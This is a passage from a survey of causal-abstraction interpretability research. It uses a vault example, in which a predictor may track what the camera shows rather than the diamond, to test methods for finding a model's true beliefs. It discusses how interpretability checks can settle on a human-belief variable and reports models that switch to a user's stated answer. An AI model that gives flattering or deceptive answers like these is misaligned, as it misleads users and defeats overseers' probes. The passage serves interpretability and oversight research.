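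Their method learns a linear map from low-level to high-level states, choosing the one whose error, averaged over interventions, is smallest in the worst environment within some radius of the observed one. They measure the radius in Wasserstein distance, which depends on how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one environment into another. A radius of zero gives the ordinary method, and a very large radius comes close to requiring the match to hold everywhere. They also derive how large the radius must be, given the sample size, for the set to contain the environment that produced the data with high probability. This guarantee covers sampling error but not changes a thief makes to the environment afterwards.

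In the vault example, suppose none of the observed runs has tampering, so *h*₁ and *h*₃ tie on every swap. In the version of the distance that Felekis and colleagues use, tampering with a fraction *e* of the runs moves the environment by √*e*, so a radius of 0.1 allows tampering in up to 1% of runs and a radius of 0.5 in up to 25%. If only the tampering rate changes, the worst failure rate of *h*₃ is about 1% at the smaller radius and 19% at the larger one, while *h*₁ never fails. Any radius above zero breaks the tie, provided that the owner's model already has a variable for tampering.

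Felekis and colleagues tested the robust method by adding random noise to the test data. In two simple simulated systems, the ordinary method was slightly better on clean data, but its error grew much faster as they added noise. In a non-linear simulation of lung cancer diagnosis, the robust method was better even on clean data. With fully noisy data from images of coloured handwritten digits, its average error was 215, against 471 for the best alternative. On data from battery manufacturing, the figures were 297 and 320, but both varied by about 150 between trials, so that difference means little.

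All these tests depended on the researchers knowing which variables cause which and which interventions correspond, but in a network, finding that correspondence is the hard part.

### When one value covers states with different effects

Some errors arise because one high-level value covers low-level states that behave differently. In *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, Xia and Bareinboim (2025) study models that break what they call the abstract invariance condition, which lets two low-level states share a high-level value only if they have the same effects, in high-level terms, on everything downstream. Total cholesterol breaks this condition because it adds together LDL and HDL, which have different effects.

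In the main example, two companies sell three insurance plans. Claims succeed 90% of the time under plans 1 and 3 but 10% of the time under plan 2. Plans 1 and 2 are cheap and plan 3 is expensive. An analyst who records only whether a plan is cheap or expensive cannot say how giving someone a cheap plan affects their chance of a successful claim, because that chance could be 90% or 10%.

Xia and Bareinboim allow the merger by letting the merged value stand for a probability distribution over the states it covers. Giving someone a cheap plan then means giving them plan 1 or plan 2 with certain probabilities. At the first company, 80% of customers with a cheap plan have plan 1, so a claim on a cheap plan there succeeds 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the time. At the second company the proportions are reversed, so the figure is 26%. In the detailed model, the company affects the claim only through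 the plan. After the merger, the company still matters even when we know the plan is cheap, because the probability of each cheap plan depends on the company.

The vault has the same problem with a real diamond and a convincing copy. Suppose the owner's model records only whether something that looks like the diamond is on the pedestal. The two objects look the same on camera, so if the predictor forecasts only the camera image, merging them satisfies the condition and the match can be exact. Now suppose the vault also has a probe that distinguishes diamond from glass by how well it conducts heat. The merged value no longer determines the probe's reading. If copies make up 1% of the objects on the pedestal, the repaired model predicts that the probe will find a diamond 99% of the time. That is correct on average, but the owner wants to know whether the object there now is the diamond. The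 99% would also change if thieves used copies more often.

The unit *h*₃ is another merger, because its value 1 covers both a safe diamond and a concealed theft. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out that no exact abstraction holds for a grouping of units when two inputs give the units the same values but the high-level model assigns those inputs different values. The score can still be 99% because each swap takes the diamond's value from the source run. Copying a 1 counts as "diamond present" if it came from an undisturbed run, and as "diamond gone" if it came from a concealed theft. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern allow each low-level intervention only one translation, so the table of error measures above follows their idea only loosely. If 1 always meant "present", every swap from a concealed theft would pass. Only comparing the diamond's value itself would then reveal the error, and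 interchange intervention accuracy doesn't do that.

Many mergers are harmless. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo about a bird trained to peck at anything red. It would be misleading to say that a target's crimson color caused the peck, since scarlet would have done the same, so "red" is the right level of detail for explaining the pecks.

A researcher can look for harmful mergers without knowing the truth about any run. She takes two runs in which the candidate part has the same value, copies the part from one into the other, and checks whether any forecast changes. If one does, that value covers states that the network treats differently. If none does, the states may still differ in a way that doesn't affect the forecasts. A diamond and its copy differ in this way when the predictor forecasts only what the camera shows.

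### When to call an error a mistake

So far, a failed swap has counted against the candidate. But if a network really does have a variable for the diamond, that variable might sometimes be wrong. Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss this with three criteria from philosophical work on representation. A part of a system represents a property if:

- it carries information about the property;
- the system uses that information to do its task;
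- it can misrepresent the property.

The idle unit *h*₄ tracks the diamond perfectly, but it fails the second criterion because the predictor never uses it. *h*₁ meets all three criteria. It misrepresents the diamond when an experimenter intervenes to set it to 0 while the diamond is in place, and the forecast then goes wrong. Geiger, Harding and Icard count this kind of error as misrepresentation for a variable in the sameness circuit.

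They then imagine a network that follows the sameness circuit almost perfectly. One pair of different faces puts it into the state it normally has for matching faces, and it gives the wrong answer. We would naturally say that the network mistakes these faces for a match. But another circuit, whose variable means "the faces match, or they are this particular pair", fits the network better. Under this circuit, the variable has the right value on every input, so the network misrepresents none of them. By their strict definition, the network implements this second circuit and not the original one. They conclude that to say a network misrepresents something, we seem to have to sometimes prefer the less accurate model.

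They give two reasons for preferring the original circuit. The larger system around the network may tend to correct the wrong answer, in which case the original circuit describes what the system is moving towards. The original circuit is also simpler, and simpler models may be better at predicting what a system will do next. A clause about one pair of faces doesn't help predict what the network will do with faces it hasn't seen.

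This reasoning is riskier for the vault. The owner could describe *h*₃ either as a diamond variable that is wrong in every concealed theft or as a camera variable that is always right. If she chooses the diamond because she accepts a 1% error, she will trust the wrong unit.

Correction might help tell the two descriptions apart, though Geiger, Harding and Icard don't propose this test. The experimenter takes a run where the candidate's value doesn't match whether the diamond is there, sets the candidate to the matching value, and checks whether the forecast improves. The table compares *h*₃ with a real diamond variable that has a blind spot and stays at 1 when thieves come through the floor. In all three cases the diamond is gone, so the corrected value is 0.

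| Candidate | Run | What the camera shows | Forecast before | Forecast after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond variable with a blind spot | Theft through the floor, no tampering | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| *h*₃ in the original predictor | Concealed theft | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| *h*₃ in the modified predictor | Concealed theft | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Correcting the blind spot repairs the forecast, so it makes sense to call it a mistake about the diamond. Correcting *h*₃ in the original predictor makes a correct forecast wrong, which suggests that *h*₃ never stood for the diamond. In the modified predictor, the correction changes nothing because the tampering value keeps the forecast at 1, so *h*₃ could be described either as mistaken about the diamond or as not standing for it at all. Training on camera forecasts doesn't push this predictor to change *h*₃, since an error about the diamond doesn't affect the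 forecast once someone has rigged the camera.

Deciding how much accuracy to give up for simplicity is also hard. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite evidence that both people and neural networks generalise in ways that fit a principle of compression. One common form of the principle adds the bits needed to write down a model to the bits needed to list its errors, and prefers the model with the smaller total. With *e* = 0.01, listing the errors of the diamond description of *h*₃ takes about 0.08 bits per swap. If the extra clause in the camera description, "or someone has tampered with the camera", takes 20 bits, the diamond description has the smaller total up to about 250 swaps, and the camera description does after that. Testers with 100 and 1,000 results would therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same unit. With enough data, the rule would also favour the circuit that copies the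 network's mistake about the two faces, as long as that pair kept turning up.

Geiger, Harding and Icard don't say how large an error is acceptable, and they hold that a good explanation depends on what people want it for. For the owner, the size of the error matters less than which cases it occurs in. The noisy diamond variable fails equally often with and without tampering, whereas every failure of *h*₃ comes from a pair in which exactly one of the two runs has tampering. She can see that pattern by sorting the failures, if she can recognise the tampering.

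## When the human's causal model is incomplete or divides the world differently

The tests so far compared the predictor with a correct model of the vault. The owner's model had a variable for tampering, and because of it *h*₁ (the unit that tracks the diamond) passed all 16 swaps while *h*₃ (the unit that holds the camera forecast) passed only 12. But people write these models, and they can leave out something important or divide the world into variables that the predictor doesn't use.

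### A vault model without tampering

Suppose the owner has never thought of tampering. Her model has one input, theft *t*, and two mechanisms, *D* = 1 − *t* and *C* = *D*, so the camera always shows the truth. The original predictor still forecasts a diamond if *h*₁ = 1 or if the tampering unit *h*₂ = 1. Someone sometimes rigs the camera, but her model has no variable for this.

For every swap, her model predicts that the camera will show a diamond exactly when the source run had no theft. Swapping *h*₁ gives a forecast different from her model's when the source has a theft and the base has tampering, because the base's *h*₂ keeps the forecast at 1. Swapping *h*₃ does so when the source is a concealed theft, because *h*₃ is 1 in that run. Each mismatch occurs in 4 of the 16 pairs, so both units match her model in 12.

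The two units tie whenever theft and tampering are independent, even if the four kinds of run aren't equally common. Both then fail with a probability equal to the chance of a theft times the chance of tampering. If thieves tamper more often than other people do, *h*₃ fails more often than *h*₁. For example, if a theft occurs in a tenth of runs, and tampering occurs in half of those runs and no others, *h*₁ fails 0.5% of the time and *h*₃ fails 5%.

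A routine step in preparing the data removes this evidence. The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues excludes pairs of inputs if the language model answers either one wrongly. Suppose the owner does the same, judging the predictor's answers by her own causal model. She later discovers a concealed theft. According to her model, the camera should have shown an empty pedestal, but the predictor forecast a diamond. She counts the forecast as an error and drops the run, although the forecast was right and her model was wrong.

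Nine pairs remain, and *h*₃ passes all of them because its only failures came from concealed thefts. *h*₁ passes eight and fails when the base has tampering without theft and the source is an open theft, the same pair that *h*₃ failed under the full model. So the human-belief variable now scores higher than the diamond variable.

The result is worse if she never learns of the concealed thefts and labels the runs by what the screen shows. She then labels a concealed theft as no theft, so her model agrees with the predictor in all four kinds of run and she drops none of them. *h*₃ passes all 16 swaps because it holds exactly the quantity she used to label the runs, and *h*₁ passes 12.

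Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, deal more openly with human models that are only partly right. They combine several simple causal models and let the input determine which one applies. Some inputs are assigned a model with no inner variables, which is trivially accurate because it makes no claim about what happens inside the network. They measure the strength of the combined hypothesis by the number of inputs it assigns to a model with inner variables.

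Researchers trained GPT-2 Small to add three numbers from 1 to 10. Up to layer 4 they could find each number separately, and at layer 11 they could find only the total. In the layers between, every partial sum matched the network imperfectly, and the sum of the first two numbers matched best. On this task and on a logic task, combinations of causal models explained more inputs than single causal models did at every level of accuracy.

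In the vault, such a combination could apply the no-tampering model to three kinds of run and leave the concealed theft unexplained. *h*₃ would still score 100% on the explained runs. Unlike dropping runs, this approach keeps the concealed theft on a list of cases the owner's model doesn't explain, where somebody might investigate it.

### An effect that tampering cannot reach

A scale under the pedestal distinguished these two units earlier, and a tamper-proof scale helps here too. We add a variable *W* = *D* to the owner's model for the scale's reading, and the predictor forecasts that reading directly from *h*₁. A swap passes only if both forecasts match her model.

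On the nine pairs without a concealed theft, *h*₁ still passes eight. Copying it always carries over the source's scale forecast, and the camera forecast fails only on the same pair as before. Copying *h*₃ changes the camera forecast but leaves the scale forecast at the base's value, so *h*₃ passes only on the five pairs where source and base agree about the theft.

| Test with the no-tampering model | *h*₁ passes | *h*₃ passes |
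|---|---|---|
| Camera only, all pairs | 12 of 16 | 12 of 16 |
| Camera only, concealed thefts dropped | 8 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Camera only, thefts judged from the screen | 12 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Camera and scale, concealed thefts dropped | 8 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Camera and scale, but tampering also fakes the scale | 8 of 9 | 9 of 9 |

In the last row, the predictor reads both forecasts from *h*₃. If the predictor computed the forecasts in two separate units instead, swapping both units together would pass all nine pairs.

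Most of the diamond's role in the human model doesn't distinguish the two candidates, because both respond to theft and both determine the camera image in every run that the owner's model gets right. They differ only where the diamond's effects differ from those of its picture. The full model described one such difference, that a rigged camera shows a diamond whether or not one is there, and the scale provides another. A single effect that tampering can't change is enough to separate the candidates, and adding effects that it can change doesn't help. If tampering can change every effect the owner knows about, her model fits the human-belief variable better than it fits the diamond.

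She can also tell from the scale that her model is missing something. A concealed theft now produces a diamond on the screen and an empty scale, and no value of *D* gives both. Without the scale, she could explain the same run by supposing no theft occurred.

The owner has to compare candidates of similar size, because copying *h*₁ and *h*₃ together passes all nine pairs even with the scale. Also, if one variable in the causal model determines every output, copying the predictor's whole hidden state passes whenever the causal model is right about the source. Pîslar and colleagues saw this in GPT-2, where a causal model whose only inner variable was the total matched perfectly at every layer.

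The other qualification is that an owner who has a scale nobody can fake doesn't need the test, because she can read the scale. The test is useful when the second effect is available only for a time, such as a jeweller's inspections during trials. If the predictor has learned to forecast them, the inspections can help her find *h*₁, and she can keep reading it after the jeweller has left.

She could also test her model on the vault itself before using it on the predictor. *But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?* (2024), a blog post on exact transformation, suggests that a model's variables are good if the model is an exact transformation of another model whose predictions about interventions we already trust. It adds that the other model can be justified in the same way, and that the chain can end with physics. The no-tampering model does not meet this condition, because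 removing the diamond changes the picture in some runs but not in others, just as raising total cholesterol has no definite effect on the heart. But she would notice this only if the camera was rigged during some of her experiments.

### Particles and fields

The owner could repair the no-tampering model by adding a variable. But adding variables doesn't help if the predictor represents the same room in other terms and so has no group of units for the diamond.

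In *Definitions of Causal Abstraction*, a review of Beckers and Halpern's definitions, John Wentworth (2020) doubted their conjecture that every strong abstraction is constructive. He argued that constructive abstraction cannot handle a change in how we divide the world, because it gives each high-level variable its own separate group of low-level variables.

Wentworth's example is a fluid made of many small particles that collide like billiard balls. One description lists the position and momentum of each particle, and another gives the density of mass and momentum at each place. He treats the two as equivalent, but they connect their variables differently. In the particle description, any particle might hit any other, so each one could affect all the rest. In the field description, each place affects only its neighbours. The equations of fluid flow have the same local structure, so they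 are a constructive abstraction of the fields and not of the particles.

For example, if a box contains two particles, the high-level variables could be the number of particles in the left half and the number in the right half. Each count depends on the positions of both particles, so we can't divide the particles into separate groups, one for each count. Which particles count toward the left half depends on where they are.

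Wentworth later withdrew the fluid as a counterexample to the conjecture because he found that it didn't satisfy Beckers and Halpern's definition of abstraction. He offered another in a comment. The low-level system puts a list of variables into random order and computes a result from each, while the high-level model computes the same results in the list's original order. Finding the result for any original position requires knowing the random order, so every high-level result depends on the low-level variable that records that order. Wentworth was fairly sure that this abstraction is strong but not constructive, though he could not rule out a different matching that would be constructive.

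Suppose a predictor keeps records of a diamond and a ruby in two slots, *A* and *B*, and a switch *s* shows which record is in which slot. If *s* = 0, *A* records whether the diamond is present and *B* records whether the ruby is. If *s* = 1, the slots trade roles. Neither slot always holds the diamond's record, so an experimenter who always swapped the value of *A* would change the diamond's record in some runs and the ruby's in others. ARC described a larger version of this problem in its objection to Demski's proposal, in which a predictor might store a claim in a place that depends on its other claims.

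An alignment map removes the difficulty by re-coding (*s*, *A*, *B*) as (*s*, diamond, ruby), where the diamond's value is *A* if *s* = 0 and *B* if *s* = 1, and the ruby's value is the other one. The map is invertible and gives the diamond its own variable. Geiger, Harding and Icard's definition of implementation allows this because the re-coding comes before the search for separate groups.

The same approach suits Wentworth's fluid, though an invertible map from particles to fields would need extra variables to track which of two identical particles is which, because densities don't include that information.

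This answer requires the experimenter to choose which maps to allow, because if she allows all of them, every network implements every algorithm. The usual restriction to linear maps doesn't work for the two slots. The diamond is present in the states (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) and absent in (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0). Both pairs of states have the same midpoint, so no plane separates the "present" states from the "absent" ones.

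### Natural latents

Another way to approach the problem is to ask which concepts two different models of the same world are bound to share. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, study this for two agents, Alice and Bob, who each have a probabilistic model of two observable quantities, *X*₁ and *X*₂. Each model also contains a latent variable, a quantity that the agent doesn't observe directly and uses to explain the observable ones. They make two assumptions:

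- Alice and Bob assign the same probability to every combination of *X*₁ and *X*₂.
- Each agent's latent explains the whole connection between *X*₁ and *X*₂, so that to someone who knows the latent, learning *X*₁ gives no further information about *X*₂. Wentworth and Lorell call this mediation.

Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses. The paper proves that she has this guarantee if and only if her latent also satisfies redundancy, meaning that *X*₁ and *X*₂ each determine the latent's value on their own. A latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a natural latent.

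Their standard example is a container of gas in equilibrium. The temperature is redundant because measuring any sizeable chunk of the gas is enough to work it out. It also mediates between chunks, because the detailed states of two chunks some distance apart are nearly independent given the temperature.

The proof is short when the conditions hold exactly. Redundancy means that Alice can compute her latent from *X*₁ or from *X*₂ and get the same value. Given the value of Bob's latent, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent, so the two computed values are independent too. But they are always equal, and two equal quantities can be independent only if they don't vary. So once Bob's latent is fixed, Alice's is fixed too, which means her latent is a function of his.

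For the converse, Bob may use either *X*₁ or *X*₂ as his latent. Using *X*₁ satisfies mediation because, once *X*₁ is known, *X*₂ gives no further information about it, and the same holds with the two swapped. Alice's latent must be a function of Bob's in both cases, so it must be a function of *X*₁ and also a function of *X*₂, which is the redundancy condition.

Two natural latents for the same pair of observables are functions of each other, so they differ only in how they encode the same information. The argument for finding the diamond depends on this kind of uniqueness. But many pairs have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if *X*₁ and *X*₂ each determine the same quantity and are independent once we know it.

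The theorems also tolerate errors, which Wentworth and Lorell measure in bits of remaining uncertainty. In their example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes whether most flips were heads, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two majorities almost always agree unless the coin is very nearly fair. Averaged over all biases, one batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other. The theorem then implies that the coin's bias determines Carol's result to within about 0.12 bits.

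In the vault example, Alice is the owner, Bob is the predictor, and the diamond is Alice's latent. The observables are the camera image and the scale reading. If nobody can tamper with either, each shows whether the diamond is there, and the diamond is a natural latent. Any variable in the predictor that fully explains why the image and the scale reading agree must then determine whether the diamond is there.

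Now suppose tampering affects only the camera and occurs in 1% of runs, while a theft occurs in half of all runs. The camera image leaves about 0.04 bits of uncertainty about the diamond, all of it due to concealed thefts. The theorem's general bound then allows a variable in the predictor to leave up to 0.08 bits of uncertainty. The camera image is such a variable, since each observable trivially mediates. The human-belief variable therefore fits within the tolerance even though it is wrong about every concealed theft.

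If the same tampering fakes both readings, the camera and the scale always agree, and the natural latent is the reading they share. Whether the diamond is present is not a natural latent, because neither reading determines it and, after a theft, both readings still depend on whether someone tampered. The theorem then guarantees that the owner and the predictor share the human-belief variable.

The diamond is exactly natural if the observables are two effects that tampering cannot change. But by redundancy, the owner could then learn from either effect whether the diamond is there, without looking inside the predictor. She may instead choose observables that she never measures, such as the left and right halves of the space where the diamond sits. Either half is enough to determine whether the diamond is there, and no camera trick can change either. The theorem requires only that she and the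 predictor assign these observables the same probabilities, not that she see them. But a predictor trained on video may not represent them, and one that models tampering better than she does will assign a different probability to a theft after a given plan. The theorem tolerates some error in mediation and redundancy, but the probabilities must match exactly.

Even when all the conditions hold, the theorem shows only that a function from the predictor's latent to the owner's exists, without identifying it. Wentworth and Lorell say that agents who want to communicate still have to work out which words refer to which latents. They also expect, but do not prove, that natural latents are common inside trained systems. Their intuition is that a system that predicts some observables from others through a narrow channel is under pressure to keep only the smallest quantity sufficient for the prediction.

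### Discovering variables without a human hypothesis

A researcher could also look for the high-level variables in the network's own structure. Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, give conditions under which this works and a learning method. They assume that the detailed system's variables influence one another only through a small number of hidden factors. If many neurons affect the same later neurons in this way, a single factor can summarise all of these connections.

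They prove that a causal model containing only the factors is then an exact transformation of the detailed system, whatever the probabilities of the inputs. This alone doesn't make the factors unique, because one factor could be split in two without changing anything observable. So they add the anchor assumption, which requires that each factor have at least one variable that influences it and no other factor, and at least one variable that is influenced by it and no other factor. The researcher doesn't need to know which variables these are. Other variables may belong to several factors, which constructive abstraction would not allow.

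A vault predictor can satisfy the assumption. Suppose several early units detect signs of theft, several others detect signs of tampering, and the later units forecast the camera image, the scale reading, and whether the seal on the camera's casing is broken. In the table, 1 means that the early units affect the forecast.

| Early units | Camera image | Scale reading | Camera seal |
|---|---|---|---|
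| Signs of theft | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Signs of tampering | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Only one pair of factors produces this pattern. One factor depends on the signs of theft and affects the camera and the scale, as a diamond variable does. The other depends on the signs of tampering and affects the camera and the seal. The scale is an anchor for the diamond because only the diamond affects it, and the seal is likewise an anchor for tampering.

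If tampering also fakes the scale reading, the causal model no longer singles out the diamond, because a different pair of factors fits equally well. One factor in that pair depends on the signs of both theft and tampering, and it determines both the camera image and the scale reading. It only has to carry what the sensors will show, so it can be a human-belief variable. As in the swap test, the diamond needs at least one effect that tampering cannot change.

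The guarantee also requires that the recorded variables have no unrecorded common causes, that each factor has at least two inputs, and that the researcher knows how many factors there are. If three factors were allowed in the table above, one of them could be the camera image. The values of a factor can be recovered only up to re-coding. If the factors depend linearly on their inputs, the re-coding can only rescale and shift them.

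Saulus and colleagues tested the method on simulated systems with known factors, using a score that is 1 for perfect recovery. It averaged 0.83 over the 13 settings in which at least one set of mechanisms was linear, and 0.63 when all were non-linear. These averages make recovery look better than it was, because even random mixes of the true factors score well above zero. In six of the linear settings, random mixes scored 0.64 to 0.70, while the learned factors scored 0.73 to 0.93. Results also varied considerably between simulated systems.

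Saulus and colleagues then trained five small networks to decide whether a number below one million is divisible by 6, and searched the 96 hidden units for three factors. The obvious method is to check divisibility by 2 and by 3. One factor had an average correlation of 0.80 with divisibility by 2. The match for divisibility by 3 was much weaker, at 0.32 on a measure that also detects non-linear relations. Irrelevant properties such as divisibility by 7 scored at most 0.14 on that measure. They find the weak match hard to interpret, since the networks may use a shortcut that works only for numbers of this size.

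They interpreted the factors by comparing them with properties they already had in mind, so the last step still depended on a human hypothesis. They did not test whether changing a factor changes a network's answers as the learned model predicts, and left that to future work.

The vault's owner would face the same naming problem, because her labels would fit a factor for what a human believes about the diamond as well as a factor for the diamond itself. The method could still help if her causal model leaves out tampering. She might find a factor her model doesn't account for, one that affects the camera but not the scale, before she had a name for it.

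## Experiments that look for world state, belief and truth inside models

Researchers have searched trained networks for the state of a game board, for what the characters in a story believe, and for whether a statement is true. Each of these experiments has some parts of the vault test, but none has all of them. The full test needs a model that works out for itself whether the diamond is there, and a person whom the evidence misleads. The search may use only labels that such a person could supply, and someone must then check its result in the cases where the person is wrong.

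### A game board inside a network

In 2023, Kenneth Li and his co-authors trained a small network only on lists of moves from Othello, a board game in which players place black and white discs and flip their opponent's. The network learned to predict legal next moves. The researchers then trained probes to read the contents of each of the board's 64 squares from the network's activations.

To test whether the network used this information, the researchers adjusted its activations until the probe's output matched a slightly different board, for example one with a single disc flipped, and let the network finish its computation. The predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. When checked against the legal moves on that board, the predictions contained about 0.1 errors on average, compared with about 2.7 without the adjustment. The method worked equally well for boards that no legal game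 can reach.

The successful probes were non-linear, and linear ones misread about a fifth of the squares. Later that year, Neel Nanda and his co-authors traced this to the choice of variables. The linear probes were trained to classify discs as "black" or "white", but the network recorded whether a disc belonged to the player about to move. A disc is black if it belongs to the player about to move and Black is about to move, or if it belongs to the opponent and White is about to move, so no plane can separate black discs from white ones in this code. With the labels "mine" and "theirs", linear probes read the board almost perfectly, and adding a vector along a probe's direction was enough to change the predicted moves.

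These experiments show that a network can build a record of a world it never observes directly, and that its later computation uses the record. But the moves fully determine the board, so a variable for the board and a variable for what an observer who follows the moves correctly believes about the board would have equal values in every game. Experiments on Othello therefore cannot show which of the two the network has.

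### What the characters in a story believe

Stories in which someone is ignorant or mistaken can separate belief from world state. Psychologists use such stories to test whether children understand that other people may hold false beliefs. If a language model answers these tests well, that alone is weak evidence that it understands this too. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes how GPT-3 matched nine-year-old children on classic versions of these tests, then did much worse when another researcher made small changes to the stories. Millière and Buckner conclude that researchers need to study how the model reaches its answers.

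*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) uses causal abstraction to study how a language model tracks what characters in a story believe. In each story, two characters each fill a container. For example, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model has to say what one of them believes a container holds, or answer "unknown" if that character has no way of knowing. Some stories add a sentence about whether each character can see what the other does. The main experiments used Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which answered 95% of questions correctly without such sentences and 92% with them.

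Prakash and colleagues propose that the model solves the task with a series of look-ups. It numbers the characters, containers and drinks by order of appearance, and with each drink it stores the numbers of the matching character and container. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model uses their numbers to find the number of the right drink, then uses that number to fetch the drink.

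An interchange intervention can show whether a state inside the model holds the drink itself or only the drink's number. Suppose the base story is the one above and the question is about Carla's cup. The answer is "coffee", the second drink. In the source story, Carla and her cup come first, and the cup holds tea. The experimenters copy the state at the last word of the prompt from the source into the base. If that state holds the drink, the answer should become "tea". If it holds only the number "first", the model should look up the first drink in the base story and answer "beer", which is wrong for both stories.

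Copying the state between layers 34 and 52 made the model answer "beer", and copying it after layer 56 made it answer "tea" in all 80 test cases. The "beer" result is much better evidence than a swap that produces the source's answer, because a vague hypothesis such as "this state has something to do with the answer" would not have predicted it.

Prakash and colleagues also narrowed each variable to a linear subspace. They computed the main directions in which the activations vary, then trained a mask to choose which directions to swap. Swapping only the chosen directions gave the same results as swapping whole vectors. Whole-vector swaps also gave the same pattern in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and in the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which is much larger than the models in the other experiments here.

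To test how the model handles sight, the experimenters ran it on a story in which one character cannot see the other and copied in internal states from a story in which she can. The model's answer changed from "unknown" to the drink when they replaced the states of the sentence about visibility in layers 10 to 23, or those of the later question words after layer 31. Between layers 24 and 31 they had to replace both, which is consistent with another look-up that connects the two places.

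Characters in these stories may not know what a container holds, but they are never wrong about it, because each container is filled only once. Whenever the right answer is a drink, it is therefore both what the character believes and what the container holds. The proposed causal model also has no variable for the container's actual contents. A swap that changes "coffee" to "beer" therefore can't show whether it changed the AI model's representation of the character's belief or of the container's contents.

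The researchers ran some of the same tests on BigToM, an existing collection of stories that does include false beliefs. Swapping between a story with a true belief and one with a false belief changed the answer in the predicted way, at similar depths. But the subspaces that held the information differed from those in the first set of stories, so a subspace found with one kind of story could not simply be reused on the other. For the vault, this suggests that a diamond variable found in ordinary runs might be in a different place in an unusual one, even if the predictor always follows the same steps.

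### A belief and a fact in the same story

The experiment closest to a vault test gives the model a belief and a conflicting fact together. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot in language models*, used stories such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The model then completes a sentence about either what Anna thinks or the cup itself. They ran the interventions on Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo-2 models with 7 or 14 billion parameters. The order of the two statements varied at random, so repeating the last colour would not work.

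Steele and colleagues first used distributed alignment search to find a small subspace that controls the model's answer about Anna's belief. When they replaced the values in this subspace with those from another story, the model answered with the other story's colour. The same subspace also controlled the answer about the real colour, with 87% to 95% of the effect it had on the belief answer. A subspace found by training on the real colour gave similar results when tested on Anna's belief. They conclude that the subspace holds a colour, whether it is the one Anna believes or the real one.

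This makes it hard to name a variable from a swap test. An experimenter who tested only questions about Anna would have labeled a subspace as her belief, and one who tested only questions about the cup would have labeled nearly the same subspace as the truth.

The difference between belief and fact appeared at the end of the question, where a different subspace seems to select which colour to report. To test this, Steele and colleagues took the model's state from a separate text about someone's belief regarding an object in a third colour, such as a green hat. They copied one subspace of that state into a question that the model would normally answer with the cup's real colour, red. The answer changed every time to blue, the colour Anna believed the cup to be, whereas it would have changed to green if the subspace held a colour. The reverse intervention, with a text about a fact, made the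 model report the real colour instead of the believed one.

The subspace that selects belief and the one that selects reality are distinct. Using the wrong one gave at most 28% of the effect, just under the 30% limit the researchers had set before testing Mistral and OLMo-2. They also checked whether the models use these subspaces without any swap. In OLMo-2, erasing the matching subspace reduced correct answers about belief from 96% to zero, and correct answers about reality from 100% to 2%. Erasing a random subspace of the same size had almost no effect. The selecting subspaces passed the erasure check that the carry variable in Llama failed, so they are unlikely to be parasite features.

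One control failed in Qwen: copying in a belief text partly disrupted the answer to a question that was already about belief, when it should have had no effect. Steele and colleagues think the copied states were slightly outside the range that such questions normally produce. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen models were also sensitive to the particular stories. They passed the accuracy requirements for both kinds of question on only one of five samples, while the 14-billion-parameter model passed on all five.

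One reason this result does not carry over easily to the vault is that the story states the cup's real colour. The model only has to remember which sentence said what, whereas the vault's predictor has to infer a concealed theft from actions that nobody has described in words. Steele and colleagues did include beliefs that the model had to infer from which of two painters a character saw. Changing which painter she saw changed the answer in about 99% of cases, and a subspace trained on stated beliefs also controlled the inferred ones. But they did not run a matching test where the model had to infer the fact.

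Another difference is that the selecting subspace acts at the end of a question. The predictor forecasts video and is never given a question, so it may have no place where it selects between what is true and what someone believes.

### Directions for truth

Other experiments look for a representation of truth in general, rather than of a particular object such as a cup or a diamond. In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported that language models represent the truth of simple factual statements along a direction in their activations. Probes trained on one set of statements worked on others, and moving the activations along this direction made the models treat false statements as true and true statements as false.

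If such a direction were general enough, the vault's owner could train a probe on plain facts and apply it to "the diamond is in the vault". In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested how far such probes generalise, using true and false statements of five types, including definitions, empirical facts, and claims about fictional worlds and ethics. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a probe trained on any one type worked well on the other four.

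They also collected cases in which a user's opinion changes the model's answer. They asked the model a science question, then asked it again with a short biography in which the user claims expertise and names an answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted its reply as a lie. On these cases, the probes trained on the five types scored only about 0.55, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means that the probe always ranks a truthful reply above a lie.

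The probes also failed on statements made under the instruction to pretend to be dishonest, where a true statement goes against what the user expects. A probe trained on all the kinds of data did well on all of them, so the model's activations did contain the information. The probes trained only on plain facts had learned a direction that agreed with this broader probe on plain facts but not elsewhere. This is a measured example of the vault's problem, because the probe fails when the truth differs from what a person expects, and fixing it requires labels from those cases.

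Ying and colleagues got weaker results from their interventions than from their probes. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, they pushed the activations along various truth directions while the model processed 1,024 factual questions, and compared the probability of the right answer with that of a plausible wrong one. Directions specific to one kind of truth raised the odds of the right answer by about 5% on average. The general direction, common to all kinds, lowered them by about 7%. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be useful for monitoring a model even if the model does not use it to produce answers. By the criteria that Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss, a direction that the model doesn't use would not represent truth.

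### A user's opinion and the model's own answer

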